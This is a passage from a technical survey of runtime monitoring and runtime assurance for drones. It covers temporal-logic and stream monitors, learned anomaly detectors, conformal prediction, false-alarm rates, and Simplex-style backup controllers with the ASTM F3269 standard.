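Another rule prohibits dangerous commands, such as restarting the flight software, between takeoff and landing. In 2000, the pilot of a Predator military drone accidentally sent a command in flight that erased the software's settings and radio frequencies. Contact could not be restored, and the crash destroyed the $3.7 million aircraft. A monitor could have recognised the command immediately, but reporting it would not have saved the aircraft unless something also blocked the command.

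R2U2 then combines its alarms in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of possible causes and effects with a probability for each link. For example, a sudden change in measured altitude could come from a faulty barometer, a faulty laser altimeter or false satellite signals. If the barometer and laser agree but the satellite reading jumps, false signals are the more likely cause.

The monitor used 40% of the registers and 64% of the look-up tables (the basic logic units) on the FPGA of a credit-card-sized board, regardless of the size of the formulas. Human work was the larger burden. Schumann and colleagues estimate that they spent 26 hours writing and correcting the rules for three experiments and another 90 on set-up and simulation. All the results came from simulations and a laboratory rig with the drone's original flight computer, so they do not show how many false alarms the rules would raise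 in ordinary flying.

### LOLA: rules as calculations on streams

Rules that need averages, maximums or geometry are awkward to write in temporal logic. LOLA, a language that Saarland University and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) adapted for drones, treats each sensor's readings as a *stream*, a series of values over time. Engineers can calculate new streams from these and attach alarms to them. In one of the simplest examples from Torens and colleagues, one alarm goes off if the drone flies above 150 metres and another if it climbs more than 100 metres above its takeoff point.

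Another of their examples subtracts the drone's speed in metres a second from the shorter of the laser's and the camera's range in metres. It issues a warning if the result is below 5 and aborts the mission if it is below 2. A drone flying at 15 metres a second with a visual range of 20 metres gets no warning, because the result is exactly 5. But that drone needed 30 metres to stop in the earlier stopping-distance example. Torens and colleagues call their limits arbitrary, but no fixed limit would suit every speed. A better rule would subtract the whole stopping distance from the visual range, which gives 20 − 30 = −10 metres for this drone.

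In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) report on about a year of work with DLR's research aircraft. They obtained the rules by interviewing the engineers responsible for each part of the system. One rule compared the distance between the aircraft's consecutive satellite-navigation positions with the distance it should have covered at its measured speed, and reported a jump if they differed by more than a metre. Another checked the mission software's state changes and raised an alarm if the aircraft spent more than 20 seconds landing without touching the ground.

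This version of LOLA ran on the same computer as the flight software, so it could have slowed the aircraft's control. In tests with real flight hardware and a simulated world, three monitors left the software's rate of 50 updates a second unchanged. When the monitors processed 100 stored readings at a time, the measured rates were between 50.1 and 50.3. Checking recorded flights of up to 15 minutes took seconds and less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. The study is better evidence that monitoring uses few computing resources than that it prevents accidents, because its experiments did not measure how many faults the rules would catch.

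LOLA's successor, RTLola, handles sensors that report at different rates and can turn its rules into an FPGA circuit. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) tested it with recorded data from superARTIS, DLR's large uncrewed helicopter. The monitor detected all 12 of the aircraft's geofence crossings.

For a second recording, people pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected satellite signals produced speed errors of up to 1.5 metres a second. The monitor reported 113 violations of the satellite-receiver rules and 36 disagreements between the receiver and the inertial sensors. Many of the rule violations had the same cause, such as too few satellites in view. A remote pilot could not deal with that many separate alarms, so a practical system would have to group them.

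Each of the three sets of rules needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts. But each used 46% to 71% of the FPGA's look-up tables, so the three together would probably not fit on one such chip. A flight test was scheduled but had not yet taken place.

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes a later flight of RTLola on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone built by the German start-up Volocopter to carry up to 200 kilograms. During the test flight, the monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground station. One set of rules identified the phase of flight from data such as rotor speeds, and another estimated how soon the drone would cross its geofence. A third set, which the team tested on the ground, checked that the remote-control system switched to its backup within 200 milliseconds of losing the main controller.

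The company's hardware and software changed often, and each stage of testing sent data to the monitor in a different format. The researchers therefore kept the rules fixed and converted the data in a separate layer. If they had edited the rules for each stage, the earlier tests would no longer have applied to the version that flew. They do not report how much computing power the monitor used or how many faults it found.

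### Copilot: does the code match the rule?

A correct rule does not help if the program that checks it contains a bug. NASA's Copilot, which grew partly out of LOLA, translates rules about streams into C, a programming language common in flight computers. The translator could make mistakes that a safety auditor cannot easily find by reading the generated code.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, present CopilotVerifier, which produces a proof for each generated C program. The proof shows that, given the same inputs, the rule and the program raise the same alarms with the same data at every step. Depending on the setting, it also shows either that the program cannot crash or that it crashes only on inputs for which the rule has no defined result, such as those that cause a division by zero.

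Suppose a monitor averages the last five height readings. The C program stores them in five memory slots and overwrites the oldest each time. The verifier first proves that the slots hold the right values at the start. It then proves that if they are right at any given step, they are still right after the next one, and both versions of the monitor raise the same alarms. Together, these proofs cover flights of any length. For a thermostat with a similar five-reading average, the verifier automatically proved all 49 small statements required.

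During development, the tool found bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory use and wrong C code. In one case, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. A monitor that relied on the sign of the vertical speed could have treated a hovering drone as climbing. The developers have fixed these bugs.

The proof by Scott and colleagues still assumes that Clang compiles the C code correctly and that their mathematical models of the compiled code and of Copilot are accurate. They check an unoptimised version, so a user who switches on optimisation also trusts Clang to preserve the program's meaning. The proof doesn't cover the functions that respond to alarms.

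NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with Copilot monitors that warned of potentially dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. Early warnings are useful because the drone is still in a mode that works. To justify the flights, the team combined the proof with random tests for crashes and measurements showing that the monitor stayed within its time and memory bounds. Scott and colleagues do not give those bounds or say how many warnings were correct.

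The proof also doesn't show whether the rule is good. If an engineer set the barometer limit in the landing rule to 50 metres instead of 5, CopilotVerifier would still confirm that the C program applies the rule as written.

### Checking the order of messages

Some unsafe decisions begin with instructions that the drone should have rejected. MAVLink, the message protocol that PX4 and ArduPilot use to communicate with ground stations, defines the format of each message but does not enforce the order in which messages may be sent. To upload a mission, the ground station first announces the number of waypoints and then sends them one by one. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) cites an ArduPilot fault in which the drone accepted fewer waypoints than announced and could then fly a mixture of the new mission and an old one.

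The delivery drone might follow four waypoints from today's route and then two from yesterday's. It would fly smoothly and its sensors would agree, so rules about oscillation or position jumps would not trigger an alarm. A message monitor can detect the fault by counting the waypoints received, since the drone is allowed to confirm an upload only after it has received all of them.

Platum, a tool by Amorim and colleagues, generates such monitors. An engineer describes each message by its sender, receiver, name, contents and the condition it must satisfy. Platum checks the description for ambiguous branches, endless loops and dead ends. If it finds none, it produces a small C program that sits between the ground station and the drone and passes on only messages that follow the description. In simulations with ArduPilot, the program added a quarter as much delay as the team's earlier tool,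 DATUM, and used less memory.

The title calls these checkers "verified", but the four checks concern the structure of the description. They don't by themselves prove that the C program matches it, whereas CopilotVerifier does prove this for Copilot. The monitor also covers only messages that cross the link, so it would miss an onboard planner's choice of a path through a tree, which sends no message across the link.

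### Monitors share the drone's errors

Like a planner, a monitor can apply a correct rule to wrong data. If the poplar on the delivery route is missing from the obstacle list and the nearest listed obstacle is eight metres away, the monitor calculates a robustness of 6.5 metres for the clearance rule. The robustness may still be that high when the drone hits the tree.

The landing rule fails in the same way if the monitor takes its second height and its vertical speed from an estimator that relies on the lidar. All three readings are then zero at 66 metres, and their robustness values are 0.2, 5 and 0.3. The smallest value, 0.2, is positive, so the monitor approves the order to stop the motors.

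Independent sensors are the most direct solution. Volocopter's rules for avoiding other aircraft followed an aviation standard that requires a second sensor to check the positions that aircraft broadcast, because an attacker can fake those broadcasts. The wiring also matters. Schumann and colleagues' monitor ran on its own chip but received sensor values through the flight software, so, as they acknowledge, it could not detect a crash of that software. Connecting the monitor directly to the sensors would solve this but require changing the aircraft.

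Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for are harder to address. Adolf and colleagues note that systems often fail because their requirements were incomplete rather than badly implemented. A monitor based on the same requirements has the same gaps. For example, no requirement covered the return command during takeoff that Chambers and colleagues tested, so such a monitor could not have had a rule for it.

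STPA, the hazard analysis described in the first section, makes such gaps less likely because it asks how each command could be unsafe. Its results translate fairly directly into temporal logic, as these rules for the delivery flight show. (The time limit is invented.)

| Unsafe command | Rule for the monitor |
|---|---|
| No corrected waypoint when a tree is on the route | G(tree ahead → F[0,0.2] corrected waypoint) |
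| Landing above a busy road | G(landing → no road below) |
| Corrected waypoint too late to avoid the tree | G(corrected waypoint → distance to tree ≥ stopping distance) |
| Climb ends below the ridge of the roof | G(climb → (climb U height ≥ ridge + 1.5)) |

These rules need data that the analysis cannot supply. The first rule works only if a sensor detects the tree, and the second requires a reliable map of roads.

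### Rules about the estimate itself

Engineers can also write rules that compare the drone's measurements with each other. The rule

G(|h₁ − h₂| ≤ 5)

allows the lidar and barometer heights to differ by at most five metres. At 66 metres, it breaks by 61 metres as soon as the lidar reads zero, which may be before the landing software decides anything. The monitor doesn't need to know which sensor is wrong. A single sensor can also contradict itself. If the lidar height drops from 66 metres to zero within a tenth of a second, the drone would have to be falling at 660 metres a second.

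These comparisons must allow for normal sensor errors. An example in Baumeister and colleagues' 2020 study calculates position from the accelerometer and raises an alarm if it differs from the satellite position by more than half a metre. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 metres after ten seconds, so the alarm would soon sound on a healthy aircraft. The study's full set of rules instead compares speeds averaged over ten seconds, which prevents the error from building up over the flight. But a satellite position that drifts slowly enough could stay within the limit.

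Consistency rules cannot detect an obstacle missing from the map, since an unmapped crane does not make the drone's height or position readings disagree. A rule limiting the map's age could help. At Tolleson, the first drone took off 169 minutes after the morning rooftop scan. With a limit of 60 minutes, the robustness at takeoff would have been 60 − 169 = −109 minutes, and the monitor would have raised an alarm before the drone left the ground. To keep flying under this rule, Amazon's crews would have had to scan the rooftops every hour instead of twice a day.

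## Monitors that learn what normal flight looks like

Engineers can train a monitor on recordings of normal flights and have it raise an alarm when a new flight stops resembling them, which can catch hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. But the monitor can also raise alarms about unusual flights that are safe and miss dangerous flights that look normal, so its value depends on how often it makes these errors.

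### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to copy its input. Its first half compresses the input into a short code, and its second half rebuilds the input from that code. The code cannot hold every detail, so the network learns the patterns that are common in its training data. It copies unfamiliar data less accurately than familiar data, so the size of the copying error shows how unusual the data is.

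Khatiri and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, Superialist, for PX4-Avoidance. It uses only the heading in the module's corrected waypoints and works as follows:

1. The monitor takes a window of 25 headings covering five seconds. It removes false jumps, so a turn from 175 to −175 degrees counts as 10 degrees and not 350.
2. It subtracts the window's average heading, which makes a straight flight north look the same as a straight flight east.
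3. The autoencoder copies the window, and the monitor calculates the mean squared error L = (1/25)·Σ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)², where rᵢ is a real heading and r̂ᵢ its copy.
4. The monitor averages L over four consecutive windows and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 0.3.

The averaging prevents alarms at ordinary turns. Each window overlaps the next by half, so a quick turn at a waypoint affects about two of them. If those two have an error of 0.4 and the other two 0.02, the average is 0.21 and the monitor stays silent. If the drone keeps swinging left and right, all four windows may reach 0.4, which triggers the alarm. (These errors are invented.)

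To get training examples of normal flight without labelling thousands of windows by hand, the researchers kept the 17,191 windows after which the drone stayed more than three metres from every obstacle for 50 seconds. Most had an error below 0.05 and very few had one above 0.2, so the researchers set the limit at 0.3. At that limit, the monitor flagged 39 training windows from four flights, which all turned out to be hesitant flights that the three-metre filter had missed.

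Heading worked better than position because the simulated drone had to turn its single forward camera to look for a way through. A drone with cameras on all sides might hesitate without turning, so its monitor would probably need a different signal.

### Hesitation as a sign of danger

Khatiri and colleagues define *decision uncertainty*, the behaviour that Superialist checks for, as the likelihood that the control system makes "inconsistent, unsteady, or even contradicting control decisions" within a short time or one part of the mission. The definition covers only the commands, so it applies whether the cause is noise, a poor algorithm or a confusing scene.

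They simulated about 5,000 PX4 flights past two boxes to find out how often such behaviour precedes danger. A search program moved, resized and turned one box to bring the drone close to both and to make repeated flights take different paths. The main results come from 731 flights that three of the researchers labelled by hand, 189 from the new search and 542 from an earlier study. A flight counted as unsafe if the drone came within one metre of a box, or within three metres on a path with a high risk of collision.

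| | New search (189 flights) | Earlier study (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights that became unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Steady flights that became unsafe | 9 of 157 (6%) | 15 of 376 (4%) |

An uncertain flight was therefore about nine times as likely to become unsafe as a steady one in the new set, and nearly 19 times as likely in the earlier set. The exact percentages are less reliable. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 66% for the 50% figure, which is probably too narrow because the 189 flights repeated only 21 layouts and so are not independent.

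In the remaining 11% to 36% of unsafe flights, the drone flew steadily into danger. A planner that gives clearance too little weight can cause this by choosing the path one metre from the tree every time. A planner that has not detected an obstacle will also keep a steady course. Superialist would probably not have raised an alarm before the crane strikes at Tolleson if neither drone detected the crane. Cutting the motors at Pendleton required no change of heading.

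### Detecting hesitation and predicting danger

Superialist detects uncertainty well but predicts danger much less reliably. In the table, *precision* is the share of alarms that were correct, and *recall* is the share of uncertain or unsafe flights that set off an alarm.

| | Precision, new search | Recall, new search | Precision, earlier study | Recall, earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting uncertainty | 90% | 84.4% | 95.7% | 93.4% |
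| Predicting danger | 43.3% | 52% | 74.1% | 87% |

A better autoencoder would not improve the second row much. Even a perfect detector of uncertainty would predict danger with only 50% and 74% precision, because the other uncertain flights ended safely.

The abstract and the main text give slightly different figures for the same results. For uncertainty, the abstract gives a precision of up to 96% and the text up to 95%, but both come from 155 correct alarms out of 162, or 95.7%. The abstract gives a warning time of "up to 50 seconds in advance", while the text gives an average of 46 seconds at a distance of 3.6 metres. In the new set, the first alarm came on average 50.2 seconds before the drone was within one metre of a box. In the earlier set the average was 42.4 seconds, and the text's 46 seconds is the mean of the two. The abstract's 50 seconds is the higher average, so some warnings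 came earlier than that, including one more than three minutes before the danger.

Such long warnings depend on the drone's hesitation. A drone that takes 46 seconds to go from 3.6 metres to one metre from the box approaches at an average of about six centimetres a second, so it must have spent most of that time hovering, turning and backing away. If it flew straight at the box at three metres a second, it would cover the same distance in less than a second. The average warning time also hides the shortest warnings, which matter most for anyone designing a response.

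The study ran entirely in a simulator, on one mission with three waypoints and no wind. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the study's lead researcher, proposes using the monitor to improve testing as well. Developers would recreate each flagged flight in simulation and generate harder variations of it. Even an alarm on a safe flight would then be useful, because a drone that hesitated and got through may not get through next time.

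### RADD: rules and models combined

Many anomaly detectors look for broken parts, so a high detection rate may be little evidence that they catch unsafe decisions. One example is RADD, which Tan, Minn and colleagues built for ArduPilot (*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, 2025). It learned most of its 44 rules from flight logs by searching for relationships that nearly always held in a given phase of the mission. Before takeoff, for instance, the throttle should be zero. Five statistical models also classify each data point as normal or anomalous. RADD raises an alarm if the drone breaks a rule or if most of the models classify the data point as anomalous.

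The researchers simulated six kinds of problem. The table shows the percentage of data points that RADD flagged and how each of its two halves performed alone.

| Test | Component fault? | RADD | Rules alone | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind too strong to finish the mission | No | 99.4% | 99.4% | 75.1% |
| Slightly weaker wind, mission finished | No | 96.9% | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| Actuator limited to 70% of its capacity | Yes | 68.1% | 28.1% | 64.3% |
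| Roll reading stuck at its maximum | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Barometer stuck at zero | Yes | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Engine shut off in flight | Yes | 98.6% | 98.6% | 91.9% |
| Normal flight (false alarms) | – | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

RADD's average detection rate over the six tests is 93.84%. Four of the tests involve component faults, and the researchers included strong wind partly to imitate the instability that such faults cause. None of the tests involves a bad path or a wrong change of flight mode, though flying on in a wind that the drone cannot handle may be an unsafe decision.

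A monitor that looks for sudden changes can easily miss a constant error, and the models did worst when something was wrong throughout the flight. In the weaker wind, the drone was unstable all the time, so the data points resembled each other and the models classified nearly all of them as normal. They also missed the stuck barometer, which a simple rule caught every time.

The false-alarm rate of 2.3% applies to single data points, so a flight with 300 points would have about seven false alarms. Tan and colleagues found that these were mostly isolated and suggest reporting only longer runs. Waiting for a run delays the warning, because RADD needs about 1.3 seconds per point on a small computer that a drone could carry. One of its five models takes nearly all of that time. Three points would take about four seconds, which is about as long as the first drone's fall at Pendleton.

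RADD's alarms are at least easy to understand, because they show which rule was broken. In a test with 20 computer science students, 18 identified the problem from RADD's output and three did from the raw data.

### What goes wrong in real flights

Simulated faults are usually clear and begin at a known moment, unlike many real ones. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) provides logs from 1,396 real PX4 flights, more than 52 hours in all, with no artificial faults added. Experts marked the periods in which the drone's state estimate seemed to disagree with its actual movement. They found nothing wrong in 900 flights and sorted most of the others into four classes.

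| Class | Flights | Marked time | Possible component faults | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 13 min | Worn propeller, failing motor | Off-centre load, poor calibration |
| External position (such as camera or lidar tracking) | 197 | 77 min | Failed sensor | Poor light, fast manoeuvres, software errors |
| Global position (satellite) | 41 | 36 min | Damaged antenna | Reflected signals, radio interference |
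| Altitude | 78 | 26 min | None named | Pressure changes, reflective ground, poor calibration |

Another 141 flights looked abnormal but did not fit any class. The position and altitude classes account for about 92% of the marked time. The labels give the class of each anomaly but not its cause, so hardware faults may have caused some of these anomalies. Still, the figures suggest that a detector tested only on broken motors and propellers would miss most of what disturbs a drone's state estimate.

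In one altitude anomaly, a drone moved up and down while its estimated height stayed the same, although no part was broken. The distance sensor and the changes in thrust both indicated the movement, but the estimator treated the sudden change as an outlier and discarded it. The estimator has to reject outliers because a single bad reading could throw the drone off course, but this reading was correct. A monitor that checked only the estimated height would have registered a steady hover.

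The flights took place mostly indoors, on custom-built drones that were partly still in development, so the frequency of anomalies is weak evidence of how common they are in commercial fleets. The labels do not mark exactly when each anomaly starts, so researchers can use them to test whether a monitor detects a problem, but not precisely how early.

### Recognising unfamiliar camera images

Like a learned policy, software that finds obstacles or landing places in camera images becomes less reliable when its input differs from its training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect this in a neural network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*).

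Before an image reaches the network, a written rule checks that the aircraft is within the approach path the system was designed for. When the researchers applied this rule to their ready-made training set, only 64% of the 12,212 images passed.

A detector of unfamiliar images measures four properties: brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). During training, it learns the usual range of each property, excluding the extremes, for example the most unusual 1%. In flight, it rejects an image if any property is outside its range. If each range excludes 1%, the detector can reject up to 4% of ordinary images, or up to 24 a minute at ten images a second, so a drone should not react to a single rejected image.

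This detector can recognise fog or a badly overexposed picture, but a thin cable changes so few pixels that all four properties stay normal. Detecting unfamiliar content requires representing what is in the picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a method that converts each image into a list of numbers reflecting its content, groups the training images by similarity, and flags any new image that does not fit any group.

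Dario and colleagues stress that a network may handle some unfamiliar images correctly yet fail on new images that closely resemble its training data. They therefore add a monitor that examines the network's internal values after it has processed an image. The monitor stores the ranges these values took during correct detections in training and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them.

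That last check has nothing to compare if the network fails to detect the runway. During a landing, the missing detection is itself a warning, because a runway should be there. But not every garden has a cable, so when a delivery drone's network detects none, this monitor cannot distinguish a clear garden from a missed cable.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The monitors described so far use limits that someone chose by looking at data. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for setting a limit with a guaranteed error rate, and it works with any monitor that produces a score.

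Suppose an operator has N recordings of normal flights that were not used in training. The score of a flight is its highest copying error. If a new normal flight comes from the same source as the recordings, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 scores. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, explain how to turn this into a limit. The operator picks an acceptable error rate ε, sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

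k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new normal flight then exceeds the limit with a probability of at most ε.

With 99 recordings and ε = 5%, k is 95, so the limit is the 95th lowest score. For ε = 1%, the limit is the highest score. For ε = 0.1%, k would be 100, which exceeds the number of scores, so the operator would need at least 999 recordings, however good the autoencoder is.

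The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the recordings and the new flight are equally probable in any order. A software update can break this condition. If Amazon had calibrated a monitor on flights before the update that preceded the Pendleton crashes, the guarantee would not have covered flights after the update.

The guarantee is also an average across flights. If one flight in ten takes place in rain, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% in dry weather and 41% in rain still averages 5%. The guarantee averages over possible sets of recordings as well, so with 99 recordings and a 5% target, the true rate for any one set will typically be between about 3% and 7%.

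A limit on false alarms does not limit missed dangers, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. To limit misses, the operator has to calibrate on dangerous flights instead. Feldman and colleagues did this by having a person watch quadcopter flights and stop each one when it began to look unsafe. Their monitor warns when the drone's state is similar enough to its state at one of those moments, and conformal prediction sets how similar it has to be. With 25 unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without warning all the time is 1/26, or about 4%. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and "unsafe" means whatever the person who stopped the flights considered unsafe.

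Other researchers have applied the method to related problems. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during a robot's run to limit false alarms per successful run. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarge the box that a network draws around a runway so that the box contains the real runway at a chosen rate. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a proof-of-concept warning system for test pilots.

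### False alarms at 6,000 flights a day

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, if dangerous flights are rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that one flight in 10,000 becomes dangerous, and that the monitor detects 90% of dangerous flights and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. In 10,000 flights, it produces on average 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. At 6,000 flights a day, roughly the number of deliveries Amazon reports, that is about 60 false alarms a day and one true alarm every two days.

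| False-alarm rate per flight | False alarms per day | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Improving detection from 90% to 100% would only reduce the 111 to 100, because nearly all flights are safe and nearly all alarms come from those safe flights.

Superialist's precision of 74% also depends on how common unsafe flights were in that test, where they made up a quarter of the total. Its alarms went off in about 10% of the safe flights, 42 of 404. If the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same but only one flight in 10,000 were unsafe, only about one alarm in 1,200 would be correct. Ordinary flights should cause fewer false alarms than layouts designed to confuse the planner, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

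How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what the drone does in response. Hovering for a few seconds does little harm. Landing at once is riskier. With 60 false alarms a day, the monitor would cause 60 unnecessary landings and prevent at most 0.54 dangerous flights. If more than about one in 110 of those landings were dangerous, the drones would be safer without the monitor.

Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms. Suppose each raises a false alarm on 1% of safe flights and detects 90% of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on one safe flight in 10,000, but both will detect only 81% of dangerous flights. As with the height sensors, a common cause of error such as rain would invalidate this calculation.

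An operator needs about 30,000 safe flights without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. That is over 20 times the number of flights in UAV-SEAD, but an operator that makes 6,000 flights a day could complete them in five days. If one flight in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 25 dangerous flights to calibrate the miss rate would take about six weeks at that pace. The operator might have to start again after every software update.

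## Taking over from an unsafe planner: backup controllers and safety filters

When a monitor raises an alarm, other software has to change the drone's path, often within a second. A switch replaces the planner's commands with those of a simpler program, while a filter changes the planner's commands only as much as safety requires.

### The Simplex architecture

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, traces the switching approach to the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues presented in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software while it runs. It has four parts:

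- an untrusted planner, which flies the drone most of the time and may be a neural network
- a *backup controller*, a simple program that can bring the drone to a safe condition
- a monitor, which checks whether the drone is close to leaving the states that the backup can handle
- a switch, which passes on the commands of either the planner or the backup

Engineers have to verify the backup, the monitor and the switch, but not the planner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that deliberately relies on verifying these small parts so that designers can use advanced controllers that no current certification standard could cover.

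On the delivery flight, the backup might only brake and hover. It couldn't deliver the parcel, but it doesn't need to. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes commands, but they reach the motors only while the monitor's checks justify relying on that controller.

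Fighter jets already carry a similar system, automatic ground collision avoidance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Here the untrusted planner is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Amazon says its MK30 drone has a monitoring computer that can pass control to a backup controller, which also fits the Simplex pattern.

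### The last moment to switch

A monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the drone is in danger. It can leave the planner in control for another monitoring period only if the backup would be able to keep the drone safe from every state the drone could reach during that period and the delay before the backup's commands take effect.

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 12 metres a second. Its backup brakes at 4 m/s² and should leave 1.5 metres of clearance. Up to 0.5 seconds can pass between one check and the moment when the brakes respond to the next. The stopping-distance formula from the section on planners gives

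12 × 0.5 + 12²/(2 × 4) + 1.5 = 6 + 18 + 1.5 = 25.5 metres,

so the monitor has to switch when the wall is 25.5 metres away.

This assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed during the half-second. If an untrusted planner instead accelerates at 4 m/s², the drone covers 6.5 metres during the delay and reaches 14 metres a second. It then needs 24.5 metres to brake, and the switching distance becomes 32.5 metres. A designer can use the larger figure or have separate, verified software cap the speed at 12 metres a second.

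Measures against false alarms also increase the distance the drone travels before the monitor reacts. If the monitor takes ten readings a second and reacts only after three bad ones in a row, the delay is 0.2 seconds, or 2.4 metres at this speed. RADD, an anomaly detector that takes about four seconds to process three data points, would add about 48 metres. Al-Eryani makes the same point about monitors in mobile phone networks, where a stricter alarm threshold and an estimate based on a window of past samples both use up time that the backup needs.

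### What ASTM F3269 specifies

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a standard for aircraft, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the untrusted part the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function". The complex function can be any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry.

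The standard adds an *input manager*, which the basic Simplex design lacks. It checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor or the backup uses them, partly by comparing independently measured quantities with a known model of how they should behave together. The earlier rule that the lidar and barometer heights must agree to within five metres is a simple check of this type.

ASTM distinguishes the limits that the aircraft must never cross from the thresholds at which the monitor acts. In the wall example, the limit is 1.5 metres from the wall, and the threshold at 12 metres a second is 25.5 metres. If the drone comes closer than 1.5 metres, the whole runtime assurance system has failed, even if the planner caused the approach.

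The system covers only problems that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. Suppose a drone's monitor detects other aircraft from all directions, but its only backup is to brake. An aircraft approaching from behind is then not covered, because braking would make the collision happen sooner. A designer who lists the monitor's and the backup's abilities separately could easily overlook this.

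A separate safety assessment determines how rigorously designers must develop the monitor, the switch and the other trusted parts. With those parts in place, designers can use software whose source code they have never seen. The 2021 edition is also meant to let them update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. A person may act as the complex function or as the recovery function. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

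ASTM approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021 and published it that November. It replaced a 2017 edition whose title referred only to the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. ASTM still listed it as active in March 2026, and the standards supplier GlobalSpec showed no newer edition in June. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who wrote about the reasons for the revision, include staff of the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center. But when ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, so following the standard did not by itself lead to approval.

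### Gatekeeper: a way out before every plan

Switching to the backup at a fixed distance works when the only obstacle is a single wall. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) notes that Simplex depends on designers being able to work out in advance all the states from which the backup can take over. In a street with trees, cranes and other drones, those states change from one second to the next.

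Several later designs therefore do more of the checking in flight, which leaves engineers less to prepare beforehand. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) lets the planner leave the region where the backup is known to work once the planner has shown that leaving is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a switch that accepts a sequence of commands only if following it would keep the system safe permanently. Such a switch could keep the system safe by rejecting every sequence, so designers also have to show that a good planner keeps control.

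The *gatekeeper* algorithm applies this idea to flight paths. At regular intervals, the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds. The algorithm builds a candidate trajectory that follows this path until a switch time t_s, then follows a backup trajectory to a place where the drone can stay safely, such as a hover in clear air. The candidate passes if all of it, including the backup part, is free of obstacles. If several candidates with different switch times pass, the algorithm picks the one with the latest switch time. The drone follows this trajectory until a new candidate passes. If none does, the drone follows the old trajectory to its safe end.

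Suppose the delivery drone flies at 12 metres a second and its sensors show 40 metres of free space. The planner proposes three more seconds straight ahead, and the backup is to brake at 4 m/s². Flying the full three seconds and then braking would take 36 + 18 + 1.5 = 55.5 metres, so that candidate fails. The latest switch time must satisfy

12·t_s + 18 + 1.5 ≤ 40,

which gives about 1.7 seconds. The drone therefore commits to 1.7 seconds of the planner's path, followed by braking.

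Half a second later, the drone has moved six metres. If its sensors again show 40 metres of free space ahead, it commits to a new trajectory and flies on without slowing down. If the planner has crashed or the camera no longer delivers images, no new candidate trajectory passes the check. The drone then flies the remaining 1.2 seconds of the old path and brakes. This works without an alarm, because the drone stops unless a new trajectory passes the check.

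The safety proof works like the earlier one for drones that share their paths. The first trajectory is safe, and only a checked trajectory can replace it. The proof holds for any planner, but it assumes that the space the drone treats as free is actually free and that the drone brakes as the model predicts.

### A formation with a shared escape route

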